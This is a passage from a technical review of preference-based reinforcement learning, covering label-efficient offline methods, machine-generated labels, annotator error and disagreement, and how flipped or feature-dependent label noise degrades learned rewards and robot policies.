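Shin and colleagues tested the method with error-free labels in mazes where a ball has to reach a fixed target. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, about ten labels in a small maze with a million recorded steps gave a score of 94 when disagreement chose the pairs and 78 when they were chosen at random. In a larger maze, about 15 labels gave 86 with disagreement and 72 with random pairs. But disagreement did worse in a traffic-merging task, scoring 89 against 110 for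 random pairs, although they claim in their discussion that it beat random pairs on all five of their main tasks.

Relabelling can also produce behaviour that isn't in the recordings. The method learned to circle an open maze continuously by joining pieces of different trips between random points. It also learned to balance a pole on a cart for 111 of 200 steps from a random controller's attempts, compared with 23 in the recordings. In a pilot study with six people, the best version of the method scored 122.6 in the larger maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

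Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Reward* that a single number per step conveys too little of what an annotator wants, and that a policy may exploit errors in the learned reward. Their method, OPPO, uses no reward model. It condenses each trajectory into a vector and trains a policy to reproduce the trajectory from that vector. It uses the comparisons to search for the vector that best represents what the annotator prefers.

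### When the labels hardly matter

Shin and colleagues also trained policies on D4RL, a popular collection of datasets for offline learning, after replacing every reward in the archive with the average. The table gives their results on the 0-to-100 scale. "Medium" data come from a partly trained robot, and "replay" data come from its earlier practice.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Labels for random pairs | Labels for pairs with most disagreement |
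|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Larger maze | −16 | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random movement | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |

In the mazes, a policy trained without any information about the goal was either little better than a random one or worse. On the last three datasets, it did almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward, or slightly better. These scores are averages of only three runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

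Copying the recorded behaviour explains some of this, because when every reward is zero, the algorithm Shin and colleagues used becomes behavioural cloning, which works well if that behaviour is good. But Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on wrong rewards can produce better policies than cloning. They trained a one-legged robot to hop forward using rewards that were zero, random or the opposite of the true ones. The resulting policies often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. They saw similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

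The effect needs both a pessimistic algorithm and a helpful bias in the data. Most offline algorithms are pessimistic in that they treat leaving the recorded situations as bad, because they can't test what happens there. In many archives, recording stops when something goes wrong, such as a robot falling over, so long trajectories tend to be good ones. A pessimistic algorithm follows these long trajectories because they keep it within the recorded situations.

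Suppose the treasure hunter's trips last ten steps, but the recording stops when the hunter falls into a ravine after two steps. A pessimistic learner assigns −1 to every missing step. The true reward is 0.5 for each recorded step.

| Reward given to the learner | Staying on the path | Falling into the ravine |
|---|---|---|
| True: 0.5 per step | 5 | 1 − 8 = −7 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Reversed: −0.5 per step | −5 | −1 − 8 = −9 |

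The learner stays on the path in all three cases because the penalty for the missing steps outweighs the reward. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it had to maximise the given reward without leaving the situations the data cover. If every policy that stays within those situations also performs well on the true reward, the choice of reward hardly matters.

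The bias can also lead the learner away from what the annotator wants. If recording stopped whenever the hunter found treasure, the same learner would avoid treasure. Li and colleagues warn that with such data even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. They also point out that the reward has more influence on behaviour when the archive is more varied, because the learner has more ways to stay within the recorded data.

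A high score after a few labels is therefore weak evidence of label efficiency unless we know how well the same algorithm does without them. Li and colleagues recommend training the algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards as a comparison. By that comparison, the labels in the table above added 81 points in the small maze and 5 on the HalfCheetah replay data. On the Hopper data, the policy trained with labels scored 10 points lower than the one trained on a constant reward.

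### Learning the environment before the preference

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, avoided D4RL for most of their tests because of this problem. They used trajectories from simulated robots that had explored without a task, seeking unfamiliar situations. Their method, FB-PbRL, learns how the environment works from these trajectories before it uses the labels.

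This first stage, the pre-training, produces two networks. The backward network turns each state s into a list of numbers B(s), which serve as features. The forward network F(s, a, z) predicts the discounted total of each feature that an agent will collect if it takes action a and then pursues the goal z. A goal is a list of weights, one per feature, so that

reward of state s = z · B(s)

value of action a in state s = z · F(s, a, z),

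where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is the same weighted sum that describes the treasure hunter, except that the features come from pre-training and nobody has named them. A policy that takes z as an input learns alongside the networks, from many different values of z.

The comparison labels then only have to determine z. The method averages B(s) over the steps of each segment to get the lists b_A and b_B. It then looks for the z that makes the labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, using the average rewards per step, z · b_A and z · b_B, instead of the totals.

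The search typically has to find a few hundred weights, far fewer than the parameters of a neural network, and it can't get stuck in a second-best solution while the features stay fixed. Together, z and the features amount to a simple reward model, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as working without one.

The number of labels needed to estimate z depends on which pairs are labelled. An error bound in the paper shrinks as labels are added, but only if the differences between paired trajectories cover every direction of the feature space. If the two trajectories in each labelled pair always match in some feature, the labels give no information about that feature's weight. The bound also includes the error left over from pre-training, which labels don't reduce.

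General-purpose features may represent a particular task poorly, so a second stage adjusts them together with z. The next table gives average returns over four tasks per robot, out of a maximum of 1,000. Each task had 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments, and the archive for each robot held 5 million steps. The labels came from a simulated teacher that declared a tie when the returns were close, except in the PointMass maze. The column for a separate reward model shows results for a method that uses the same pre-training but fits an ordinary reward network to the labels.

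| Robot | Best older method | Search for z only | Pre-training with a separate reward model | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 714 | 847 |
| PointMass maze | 338 | 69 | not reported | 571 |

The figure of 424 is the average of the four returns that Yang and colleagues list for the Cheetah, although they print the average as 345. Relabelling, in the version by Shin and colleagues, was the best older method on every robot except the Cheetah. OPPO scored 248 on the Walker and 569 on the Quadruped, against 254 and 631 for relabelling, so dropping the reward model brought no advantage in these tests. Pre-training did bring an advantage, and even with a separate reward model it beat the older methods on all three robots with results.

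Yang and colleagues then reduced the number of labels in a harder version of the test, with 400 segments of 25 steps each. On the Quadruped, going from 2,000 comparisons to 200 lowered the average return by only about 10 per cent, from 826. The method still did better than PSM, which scored 619. PSM also learns features in advance, but it receives the true reward for 10,000 steps. On the Walker, the method started at 699, just above PSM's 689, and scored lower than PSM with fewer than 500 comparisons.

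Cutting the budget from 2,000 pairs to 200 may remove less than 90% of the information. With 400 segments, each segment appears in ten of the 2,000 pairs on average, and many of the comparisons partly repeat one another. With 200 pairs, each segment appears about once. The curve might be steeper if every comparison involved new segments.

More labels cannot make up for missing trajectories. In the PointMass maze, the robot starts in the top left room, and the archive contains few visits to the bottom right. With 2,000 comparisons, FB-PbRL scored 927 for reaching the top left goal and 6 for reaching the bottom right one. Methods that received true rewards also did poorly on the bottom right goal, scoring at most 236.

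Yang and colleagues also used small sets of human labels. Their method succeeded 71 per cent of the time at pressing a button with a robot arm after learning from 200 comparisons, about as often as a method that learns from ranked lists. It scored 70 and 89 on two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, with 100 comparisons, although more than half of the labels contradicted the task's reward. One dataset came from human demonstrations and the other from a policy that imitated them, so good recorded behaviour may have mattered more than the labels, as it did on some of the D4RL datasets.

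### Labels from the reward model itself

A reward model can also label pairs itself and learn from the result. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, brought this idea to learning from comparisons. Their method applies the current reward model to unlabelled pairs and turns its predictions into pseudo-labels, but keeps only those above a confidence threshold. The training penalty is

penalty on real labels + λ × penalty on the pseudo-labels that pass the threshold,

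where λ sets the importance of the pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and the threshold to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these thresholds correspond to a predicted lead of 4.6 or 6.9 in total reward, so only lopsided pairs pass.

SURF also makes several examples from each labelled pair by cutting both segments to a shorter length at random positions and keeping the label. This assumes that the annotator would give the same answer for the shorter segments. That can fail if a hunter picks up the treasure in the last second of a segment and the cut removes that second.

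Park and colleagues added both techniques to PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from comparisons while the robot practises. On a robot manipulation task with a few hundred comparisons, this raised the success rate from about 50 per cent to nearly 100. The simulated teacher made no mistakes, so the reward model started from correct labels.

Suppose we train a reward model on 200 real labels, apply it to 10,000 unlabelled pairs, and keep only the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.99. If we keep predictions for 40 per cent of the pairs and 90 per cent of those are right, we add 4,000 labels, of which 400 are wrong. With accurate confidence estimates, no more than about 40 would be wrong, so the model must be overconfident.

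These 400 errors do more harm than 400 labels reversed at random. Random errors would be spread across all kinds of pairs, so about nine in ten labels would still be correct for each kind. A reward model fitted to those labels would underestimate the differences between segments but usually rank the segments correctly.

A model's labelling errors cluster where it has learned the preference wrongly. Suppose its 200 real labels never separated the effect of treasure from that of walking distance, and it has wrongly learned that the annotator likes long walks. It will then mislabel pairs of routes with equal treasure and different lengths. If 500 of the 4,000 new labels are for such pairs and include all 400 errors, four out of five of these labels are wrong. Training on them teaches the model to prefer the longer route with a probability of about 80 per cent, and a few real labels to the contrary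 would be outnumbered.

The errors are also hard to detect. If a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, a pseudo-label with that answer adds only 0.01 to the training loss. A randomly flipped label on a pair that the model predicts correctly with the same confidence adds 4.6, which makes it much easier to spot. Training on the wrong pseudo-labels makes the model more confident, so more pairs of the same kind pass the threshold in the next round. Asking people to label pairs on which several models disagree won't help if the models all share the mistake. The surest remedy is to collect new human labels for this kind of pair.

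### Labels from other machines

Labels from a different source are less likely to repeat the reward model's mistakes, though they contain others. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, use a vision-language model, which places images and text in a common space so that matching images and descriptions are close together. Their method, PrefVLM, takes a written description of the task, such as "open the door", and measures how well each frame of a segment matches it. It adds up the scores and prefers the segment with the higher total. (The formula as printed gives the label to the other segment, so anyone reproducing the method should reverse it.)

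These scores are crude, because even for an expert's trajectory the match with the description rises and falls in ways unrelated to the robot's progress. PrefVLM therefore compares each machine label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they strongly disagree. A person labels a sample of the remaining pairs. PrefVLM also uses these human labels to train two small layers added to the vision-language model, and trains the same layers to predict the robot's action from the images before and after it.

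On five robot manipulation tasks, Ghosh and colleagues matched or exceeded the success rates of earlier methods with up to half as many human labels. The labels that PrefVLM reverses have the same weakness as pseudo-labels, because the reward model's own predictions override the machine label. If the reward model has wrongly learned that the annotator likes long walks, it can turn a correct machine label into a wrong one.

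Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, use no human labels at all. They compare a robot's trajectories with a small number of expert demonstrations and prefer segments that make more progress. Each frame of a demonstration serves as a subgoal, and the robot has to reach the subgoals in order. P(t, j), a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely the robot's view at time t resembles subgoal j. The coverage of that subgoal is

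C(t, j) = max{ C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j) }.

The robot's coverage of a subgoal is either its existing value or the previous subgoal's coverage multiplied by the current resemblance, whichever is higher. Suppose a robot has to grasp a cup and put it in a sink. If its coverage of the grasp never rises above 0.2, its coverage of the sink can't exceed 0.2 either, even if its hand ends up in exactly the right place.

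A segment's score is the progress at its end minus the progress just before it began. Adding up the progress at every step would favour segments from late in the task. A segment that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 would beat one that moves from 0.1 to 0.5, although the second makes four times as much progress. Luu and colleagues discard pairs with nearly equal scores. They also compare each segment with several demonstrations and keep the highest score, so that a robot isn't penalised for using a different but equally good technique.

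The resulting labels train the policy directly, making actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. Luu and colleagues report that, on a set of long manipulation tasks, this works better than supervised fine-tuning. The method relies on experts to provide demonstrations instead of annotators to label segments, and its labels can reflect only what those experts wanted. If they all took the middle route to the treasure, the method would score the short route by its resemblance to the middle one, and a hunter who prefers the short route would have to supply new demonstrations.

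## What errors do real annotators make, and how often?

Most experiments on comparison labels use simulated teachers, which can label thousands of pairs in seconds. The results apply to people only if people make similar mistakes. *B-Pref* offers six such teachers. Each starts from the true reward of a task and departs from it in at most one way:

| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
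| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward | No errors |
| Mistake | Reverses labels at random | 10% of labels |
| Stochastic | Errs more often when the totals are close | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no label when both segments are poor | Minimum total reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close | Minimum difference |

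The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in total reward multiplied by a constant β. At β = 1, it gives the wrong answer on 27 per cent of pairs whose total rewards differ by 1. This rate depends on the units of the reward. If we measure the reward in units a tenth the size, the difference becomes 10, and the same teacher almost never errs. Two studies that both use β = 1 may therefore test very different amounts of noise.

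The myopic teacher multiplies the reward at step t of a segment with H steps by γ^(H−t). With γ = 0.9, the first step of a ten-step segment counts 0.39 times as much as the last. Suppose the treasure hunter finds 3 units of treasure on the first step of clip A and 2 units on the last step of clip B. Their discounted values are about 1.2 and 2, so the teacher prefers clip B even though clip A has more treasure. It will make the same mistake every time it compares these clips, so this is feature-dependent noise.

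Skipped pairs and ties are not errors. In the *B-Pref* experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the teacher that skips pairs and the teacher that marks ties both led to better results than the oracle, which always picks a winner. But skipping changes what the labels cover, so if a teacher skips every pair of poor segments, the reward model learns little about which failures are worse.

*B-Pref* acknowledges that these teachers may not exactly match real human behaviour, and suggests combining them. All six judge by the same reward that the benchmark uses to score results, whereas a person may have other standards.

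### How people judge behaviour

People notice things that a reward leaves out. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared labels from its own authors, who know robotics well, with those of an error-free simulated teacher, and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one task, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. The human annotators considered which way the robot was heading, but the teacher only added up the reward within each clip.

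The same study trained two kinds of reward model on the human labels. One scored each step separately and added up the scores, as the standard formula assumes. The other could take earlier steps into account and weight some steps more than others. On four datasets of hopping and walking robots, policies trained with the simpler model averaged 62, while those trained with the more flexible model averaged 84, the same as policies trained on the benchmark's own reward. Since the labels were the same, some answers that would count as errors under the simpler model probably contained useful information. In the maze, the flexible model gave the most weight to decisive moments, such as a turn towards the goal or a fall onto the robot's back. The myopic teacher can't reproduce this pattern, because it favours the end of a clip whatever happens there.

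People are also less consistent than a program. *PrefMoE* describes four crowd workers who respond differently to the same pair of trajectories. One prefers the first, one prefers the second, one has no preference and one skips the pair. A single worker may also answer the same question differently another time.

Better instructions can reduce errors considerably. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. They compared the workers' labels for a left-turn driving task with their own under three conditions. In the first, workers saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five labelled examples with explanations. In the third, the researchers added a filter that discarded labels whose accuracy was too low on a small set of expert-labelled pairs. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement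 with the experts reached 98 per cent. That figure covers only labels that passed the filter, so it doesn't show how often an untrained worker is right.

Agreement also depends on the question. *AlignDiff* (2023) asked three annotators to compare simulated robots on several attributes. They agreed well on concrete ones such as speed, but less on "humanness", which each person judged by different criteria. The study counted agreement only when all three gave the same answer, which would happen a quarter of the time if they chose at random between two clips.

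For language tasks, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an agreement rate of about 77 per cent between researchers and labellers. It comes from a 2020 study of text summaries by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, who worked closely with their labellers to keep agreement high. This rate is compatible with several error rates. If the researchers were always right, the labellers were wrong 23 per cent of the time. If both groups erred independently at the same rate e, they would agree with probability

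(1 − e)² + e²,

which is 77 per cent when e is about 13 per cent. If they simply had different tastes, perhaps nobody made a mistake. The survey also cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings disagree significantly with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

Some apparent errors occur because annotators who see no difference between two responses still have to pick one, so they answer more or less at random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses graded labels, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", plus a tie. Its method learns how large a difference in reward separates one grade from the next. On new data, it predicted the annotator's grade to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

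### The Adroit audit

Yang and colleagues checked the human labels for the two pen-turning datasets in the Adroit benchmark against the benchmark's reward. In pen-human, the set of human demonstrations, 60 per cent of the labels contradicted the reward, as did 55 per cent in pen-cloned, the set from the imitating policy. The researchers call both sets exceptionally noisy.

Labels from coin tosses would contradict the reward about 50 per cent of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result for pen-cloned is compatible with labels unrelated to the reward, and the result for pen-human is only slightly outside the usual range for such labels. The labels come from *Preference Transformer*, which used experts to avoid the noise of crowdsourcing. Experts who judged by the goal that the reward measures, and made occasional mistakes, would surely agree with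 the reward more often than coin tosses would.

The annotators were more likely judging something other than the benchmark's reward. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes a protocol in which researchers define a set of desirable behaviours and annotators label the clips accordingly. A one-legged hopping robot, for example, should keep its balance and not fall over, but the benchmark also rewards moving forward. A robot that stands still therefore follows the instruction but fails the task, and one method did learn to stand still from 200 such labels. The study describes the benchmark's reward for the pen task as sparse. If most short clips earn almost the same total reward, tiny differences will decide whether a label counts as a contradiction.

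The policies trained on the Adroit labels don't settle the question. DPPO, the method proposed in that study, scored 76 on pen-human and 75 on pen-cloned. Two standard algorithms scored 42 to 54 with the true reward, but Yuan and colleagues got 78 and 83 with one of them. Another method, LiRE, scored 5 and 14 with the same human labels as DPPO. The scores evidently depended heavily on the method and its settings.

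In a follow-up test, Yang and colleagues randomly reversed simulated labels on four tasks with a four-legged robot. As the flip rate approached 50 per cent, both their method and DPPO performed worse, and the gap between them narrowed. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their Adroit results. But any method should get worse as the flip rate approaches 50 per cent, because labels flipped at that rate contain no information. The test does not show that the human labels were random, and they may have expressed a consistent preference that differs from the reward.

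People's labels can be better than the reward they contradict. Yuan and colleagues designed a reward with eight components for three driving scenarios. Policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for policies trained on the reward itself and 63 per cent for policies trained on labels derived from it. In the left-turn scenario, the rates were 70, 53 and 52 per cent. These are averages of only three runs, but they show why a label that contradicts a hand-written reward is weak evidence that the annotator made a mistake.

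### "Noisy" labels in language datasets

Published noise rates for language datasets vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these estimates:

| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Flagged as possibly noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
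| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source program, not from people rechecking the labels. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. A flagged label is therefore hard to predict, but it may still be correct.

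A further problem with the two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, is that Pan and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the responses. Their reward models score one response at a time, with a yes-or-no label for each, but the annotations in these two datasets are comparisons. For the first three datasets in the table, Pan and colleagues create the label by checking whether a response's recorded score is above the median. For HH-RLHF and SHP, the obvious way would be to mark the preferred response in each pair as good and the other as bad.

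If each preferred response were labelled good and each rejected one bad, correct comparisons would produce many apparent errors. Suppose one pair contains responses of quality 9 and 8, another contains responses of quality 3 and 2, and the annotator correctly prefers the 9 and the 3. The 8 is then labelled bad and the 3 good, so a sensible model will disagree with two of the four labels.

HH-RLHF also combines labels collected under different instructions. Some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An annotator judging helpfulness could prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous question that an annotator judging harm would reject, even though both followed their instructions.

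Low estimates can be misleading too. If annotators favour longer answers regardless of quality, a model will learn to predict this bias, and Cleanlab will flag few labels. This is a particular concern for UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 alone scored the responses and may have made the same kinds of mistake throughout.

### Error or disagreement?

The reservoir example showed that pooled labels can look the same whether annotators have different tastes or share one preference and waver. Outright errors can also look like different tastes. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the middle route over the short one, perhaps 60 want treasure and 40 hate walking, or perhaps all 100 prefer the middle route but err 40 per cent of the time. Sending everyone along the middle route would be right if the 40 made mistakes, but wrong for those 40 if they hate walking.

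If we know who gave each answer, we can ask the same people again to distinguish differences in taste from random error. Annotators with different tastes will repeat their first answers, while those who err at random 40 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But someone who always overlooks the same detail will also repeat their answer, so this test can't separate taste from a consistent mistake.

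We can also ask each person about several pairs. Suppose we add the long route, and each of the three possible pairs splits 60 to 40 in favour of the longer route. If the split reflects taste, 60 per cent of people choose the longer route every time and 40 per cent choose the shorter one every time. If everyone prefers longer routes but errs on 40 per cent of answers, only 28 per cent of people will choose the longer route every time or the shorter one every time. Another 24 per cent will give circular answers, such as preferring long to middle, middle to short and short to long.

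Anonymous labels for just three pairs can rule out some models of annotator error. If a crowd shares one preference and follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60 per cent preference for long over middle and for middle over short implies a 69 per cent preference for long over short, because the differences in score add up. A 60–40 split on all three pairs therefore rules out such a crowd, but not one with a fixed error rate of 40 per cent.

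Another check is to include a pair with an obvious answer, such as two routes of equal length, one of which has more treasure. Treasure lovers and people who hate walking should choose the same route, while error-prone annotators will still often get it wrong. Graded labels can also help. If annotators who disagree each call their choice "significantly better", they probably have different tastes, whereas "negligibly better" from both suggests that the options are nearly equal.

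*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes how combining labels from several annotators can remove noise, for example through weighted majority votes. If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote discards the minority's preference.

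### How a reward model combines hidden differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, including annotators' tastes, instructions and random errors.

They prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks the options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a model that can give each option any score, and a penalty on large scores.

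Random errors need not change this ranking. If everyone has the same preference and the same error rate on every pair, below one half, better options still win more of their comparisons. Differences in taste are harder to combine. Suppose 60 hunters have a weight of 0.8 on treasure and 40 have a weight of 0.2:

| Route | Score for the 60 | Score for the 40 | Average score | Borda count, honest labels | Borda count, tactical labels |
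|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.68 | 40% | 20% |
| Middle | 5.4 | −2.4 | 2.28 | 50% | 70% |
| Long | 7.0 | −8.0 | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |

With honest labels, the reward model ranks the long route first, although the middle route has the highest average score. Compared with the middle route, the long route gives 60 hunters only 1.6 more points each, while the other 40 lose 5.6 points each. Comparison labels record which route a hunter prefers, but not by how much. The average score includes the size of each gain or loss, but ranking routes by it requires assuming that a point is worth the same to everyone.

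Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their labels will mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

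The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example, the 40 hunters like the short route best and the long route least. If they pretend to prefer the middle route to the short one, the middle route's Borda count rises to 70 per cent, as the last column shows. The middle route then beats the long one, which is a better outcome for them. Their labels for that pair are false, but asking them again wouldn't reveal this, because they have the same reason to lie each time.

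## How much do wrong comparison labels damage the learned reward and policy?

The damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many. A small share of labels that are wrong about one feature can reverse a learned preference that a much higher rate of random errors would leave intact.

### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers segment A to segment B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e. We see a label in favour of A if the annotator chose A and the label stayed the same, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped. The probability of seeing it is therefore

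(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If the probability that A is preferred is p = 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, the labels will favour A with probability 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.9 means that A leads by 2.20 in total reward, while 0.74 means a lead of 1.05. A reward model that fits the noisy labels will therefore learn about half the true gap.

Wrong labels shrink large reward gaps the most. When one label in five is flipped, a gap of 0.41 becomes 0.24, but a gap of 4.60 becomes 1.35. No gap can appear larger than 1.39, because even the most obvious pair gets the wrong label one time in five.

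Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the ranking:

observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

If the error rate e is below one half, the better segment wins most of its comparisons, and enough labels will reveal the right order. At one half, the labels contain no information about which segment is better. Above one half, the order reverses, and more labels only add evidence for the wrong ranking.

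The formula also shows how many more labels are needed when some are wrong. If p = 0.6, correct labels favour A 10 percentage points more often than chance, and about 100 of them are enough to make that margin twice its standard error. A flip rate of 0.2 cuts the margin to 6 points, so reaching the same threshold takes about 280 labels. A flip rate of 0.4 cuts it to 2 points, which takes 2,500. In general, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate.

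A learned reward can rank segments correctly and still lead to wrong decisions when outcomes involve chance. Suppose three outcomes have true total rewards of 0, 1 and 8. A gamble with a one-in-five chance of 8, and 0 otherwise, averages 1.6, which beats a certain reward of 1. Now suppose a fifth of the labels flip at random, and we fit a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited comparisons, equally many for each pair. The model learns rewards of about 0, 0.43 and 1.61. The gamble now averages 0.32, which is less than 0.43, so a policy trained on these rewards takes the certain outcome.

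### Errors about one feature

Suppose one comparison in ten shows two routes with equal treasure but different lengths. The annotator prefers the shorter route with probability 0.9 but often misjudges length, so 70 per cent of these labels flip. All the other labels are right. The average flip rate is 7 per cent, lower than that of *B-Pref*'s error-prone teacher and probably lower than that of many human annotators.

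In the affected pairs, the shorter route wins with probability (1 − 1.4) × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.34. The reward model therefore learns that the longer route leads by 0.66, although the shorter one actually leads by 2.20. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly across all pairs, the shorter route would still win 84 per cent of the time, and the model would correctly learn that it leads, by 1.69.

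If longer routes always have more treasure in the other nine-tenths of the pairs, the labels on those pairs can't correct this. The model then learns about length only from the affected pairs.

### From a wrong reward to a wrong choice

An error in the learned reward does harm only if it changes what the policy does. Regret measures this harm as the true reward of the best action minus the true reward of the action the policy chooses. If randomly flipped labels halve every difference in learned reward between the treasure hunter's routes, the best route still ranks first, so the regret is zero.

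Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove how regret depends on the error in the reward for a choice between single actions. Their bound is

regret ≤ constant × (squared reward error)^(1 / (3 − 2α)),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best action rarely wins by a narrow margin. Suppose more data cuts the squared error to a thousandth. The bound then falls to a tenth if α is 0, to about a thirtieth if α is 0.5, and almost to a thousandth if α is close to 1. Clear preferences therefore make a policy much less sensitive to errors in the reward.

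Luo and colleagues trained a network on 16,384 simulated comparisons between two actions. In 10 to 80 per cent of the comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of corrupted comparisons rose, regret increased and varied more from run to run. The corrupted labels were close to coin tosses, so about half were still right by chance. Corrupting 80 per cent of the comparisons therefore corresponds to flipping about 40 per cent of the labels, which is below the point at which rankings reverse.

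### Flip rates and returns in simulated robots

A robot makes many choices in a row, so mistakes in its reward can add up. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels on six simulated tasks. A simulated teacher compared segments by their true return, and the researchers then reversed 10 to 40 per cent of its labels. The table shows the average final returns with random errors over five runs of PEBBLE, a method that does not try to detect wrong labels.

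| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Quadruped, walking | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 |
| Robot arm, hammering | 2,478 | 1,608 | 437 | 468 |
| Robot arm, sweeping | 850 | 217 | 115 | 37 |
| Robot arm, pressing a button | 2,216 | 1,103 | 259 | 237 |

Walker and HalfCheetah each had 1,000 labels. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, these contain about as much information as 640 correct labels at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 360 at 20 per cent, 160 at 30 per cent and 40 at 40 per cent. The steep drop at the end is roughly what we would expect from so little information. The rule may understate the damage, since a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels when it trains repeatedly on a small dataset.

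The study has no runs with error-free labels, so we can't tell how much damage a 10 per cent error rate does compared with none. The robots also learned by practising, so they lacked the protection against a wrong reward that some offline datasets give.

SURF, which adds pseudo-labels from its own reward model, did worse than PEBBLE on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped at every rate of random errors. On HalfCheetah it scored 396 with 10 per cent random errors and 71 with 40 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-labels amplify the teacher's mistakes. If so, the effect depends on the task, because SURF had a higher return than PEBBLE in 8 of 12 comparisons on the robot arm. There are also no error-free runs to compare, so we can't rule out that SURF was weaker at walking and running even without wrong labels.

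### Feature-dependent noise

The main purpose of the study was to test errors that depend on the content of the segments. Li and colleagues use the same formula as above, but replace the constant e with a function N(A, B) that gives each pair its own probability of a flip. They tried several versions:

| Type of noise | Labels most likely to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Pairs of trajectories that are close together, either in their raw states and actions or after a network has compressed them |
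| Magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in one feature, such as the force in the robot's joints |
| Margin | Pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal totals |
| Hybrid | Pairs that rank high on a mixture of margin and either similarity or magnitude |
| Adversarial | Pairs for which the current reward model already favours the wrong answer |

The printed formula for magnitude noise needs correcting before reuse. If it gives a pair a flip probability of N, it gives the same pair a probability of 1 − N when the order is reversed. Half of all labels would then flip if pairs were in random order, so the study's rates of 10 to 40 per cent must come from some further step.

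Li and colleagues ran most of their tests with RIME, a method that filters out labels that strongly contradict its reward model. On the HalfCheetah, RIME scored 309 with 40 per cent random errors, but only 2 with margin noise and 0.04 with a hybrid of margin and similarity noise. On the Walker, however, margin noise did less harm than random errors at every rate except 40 per cent.

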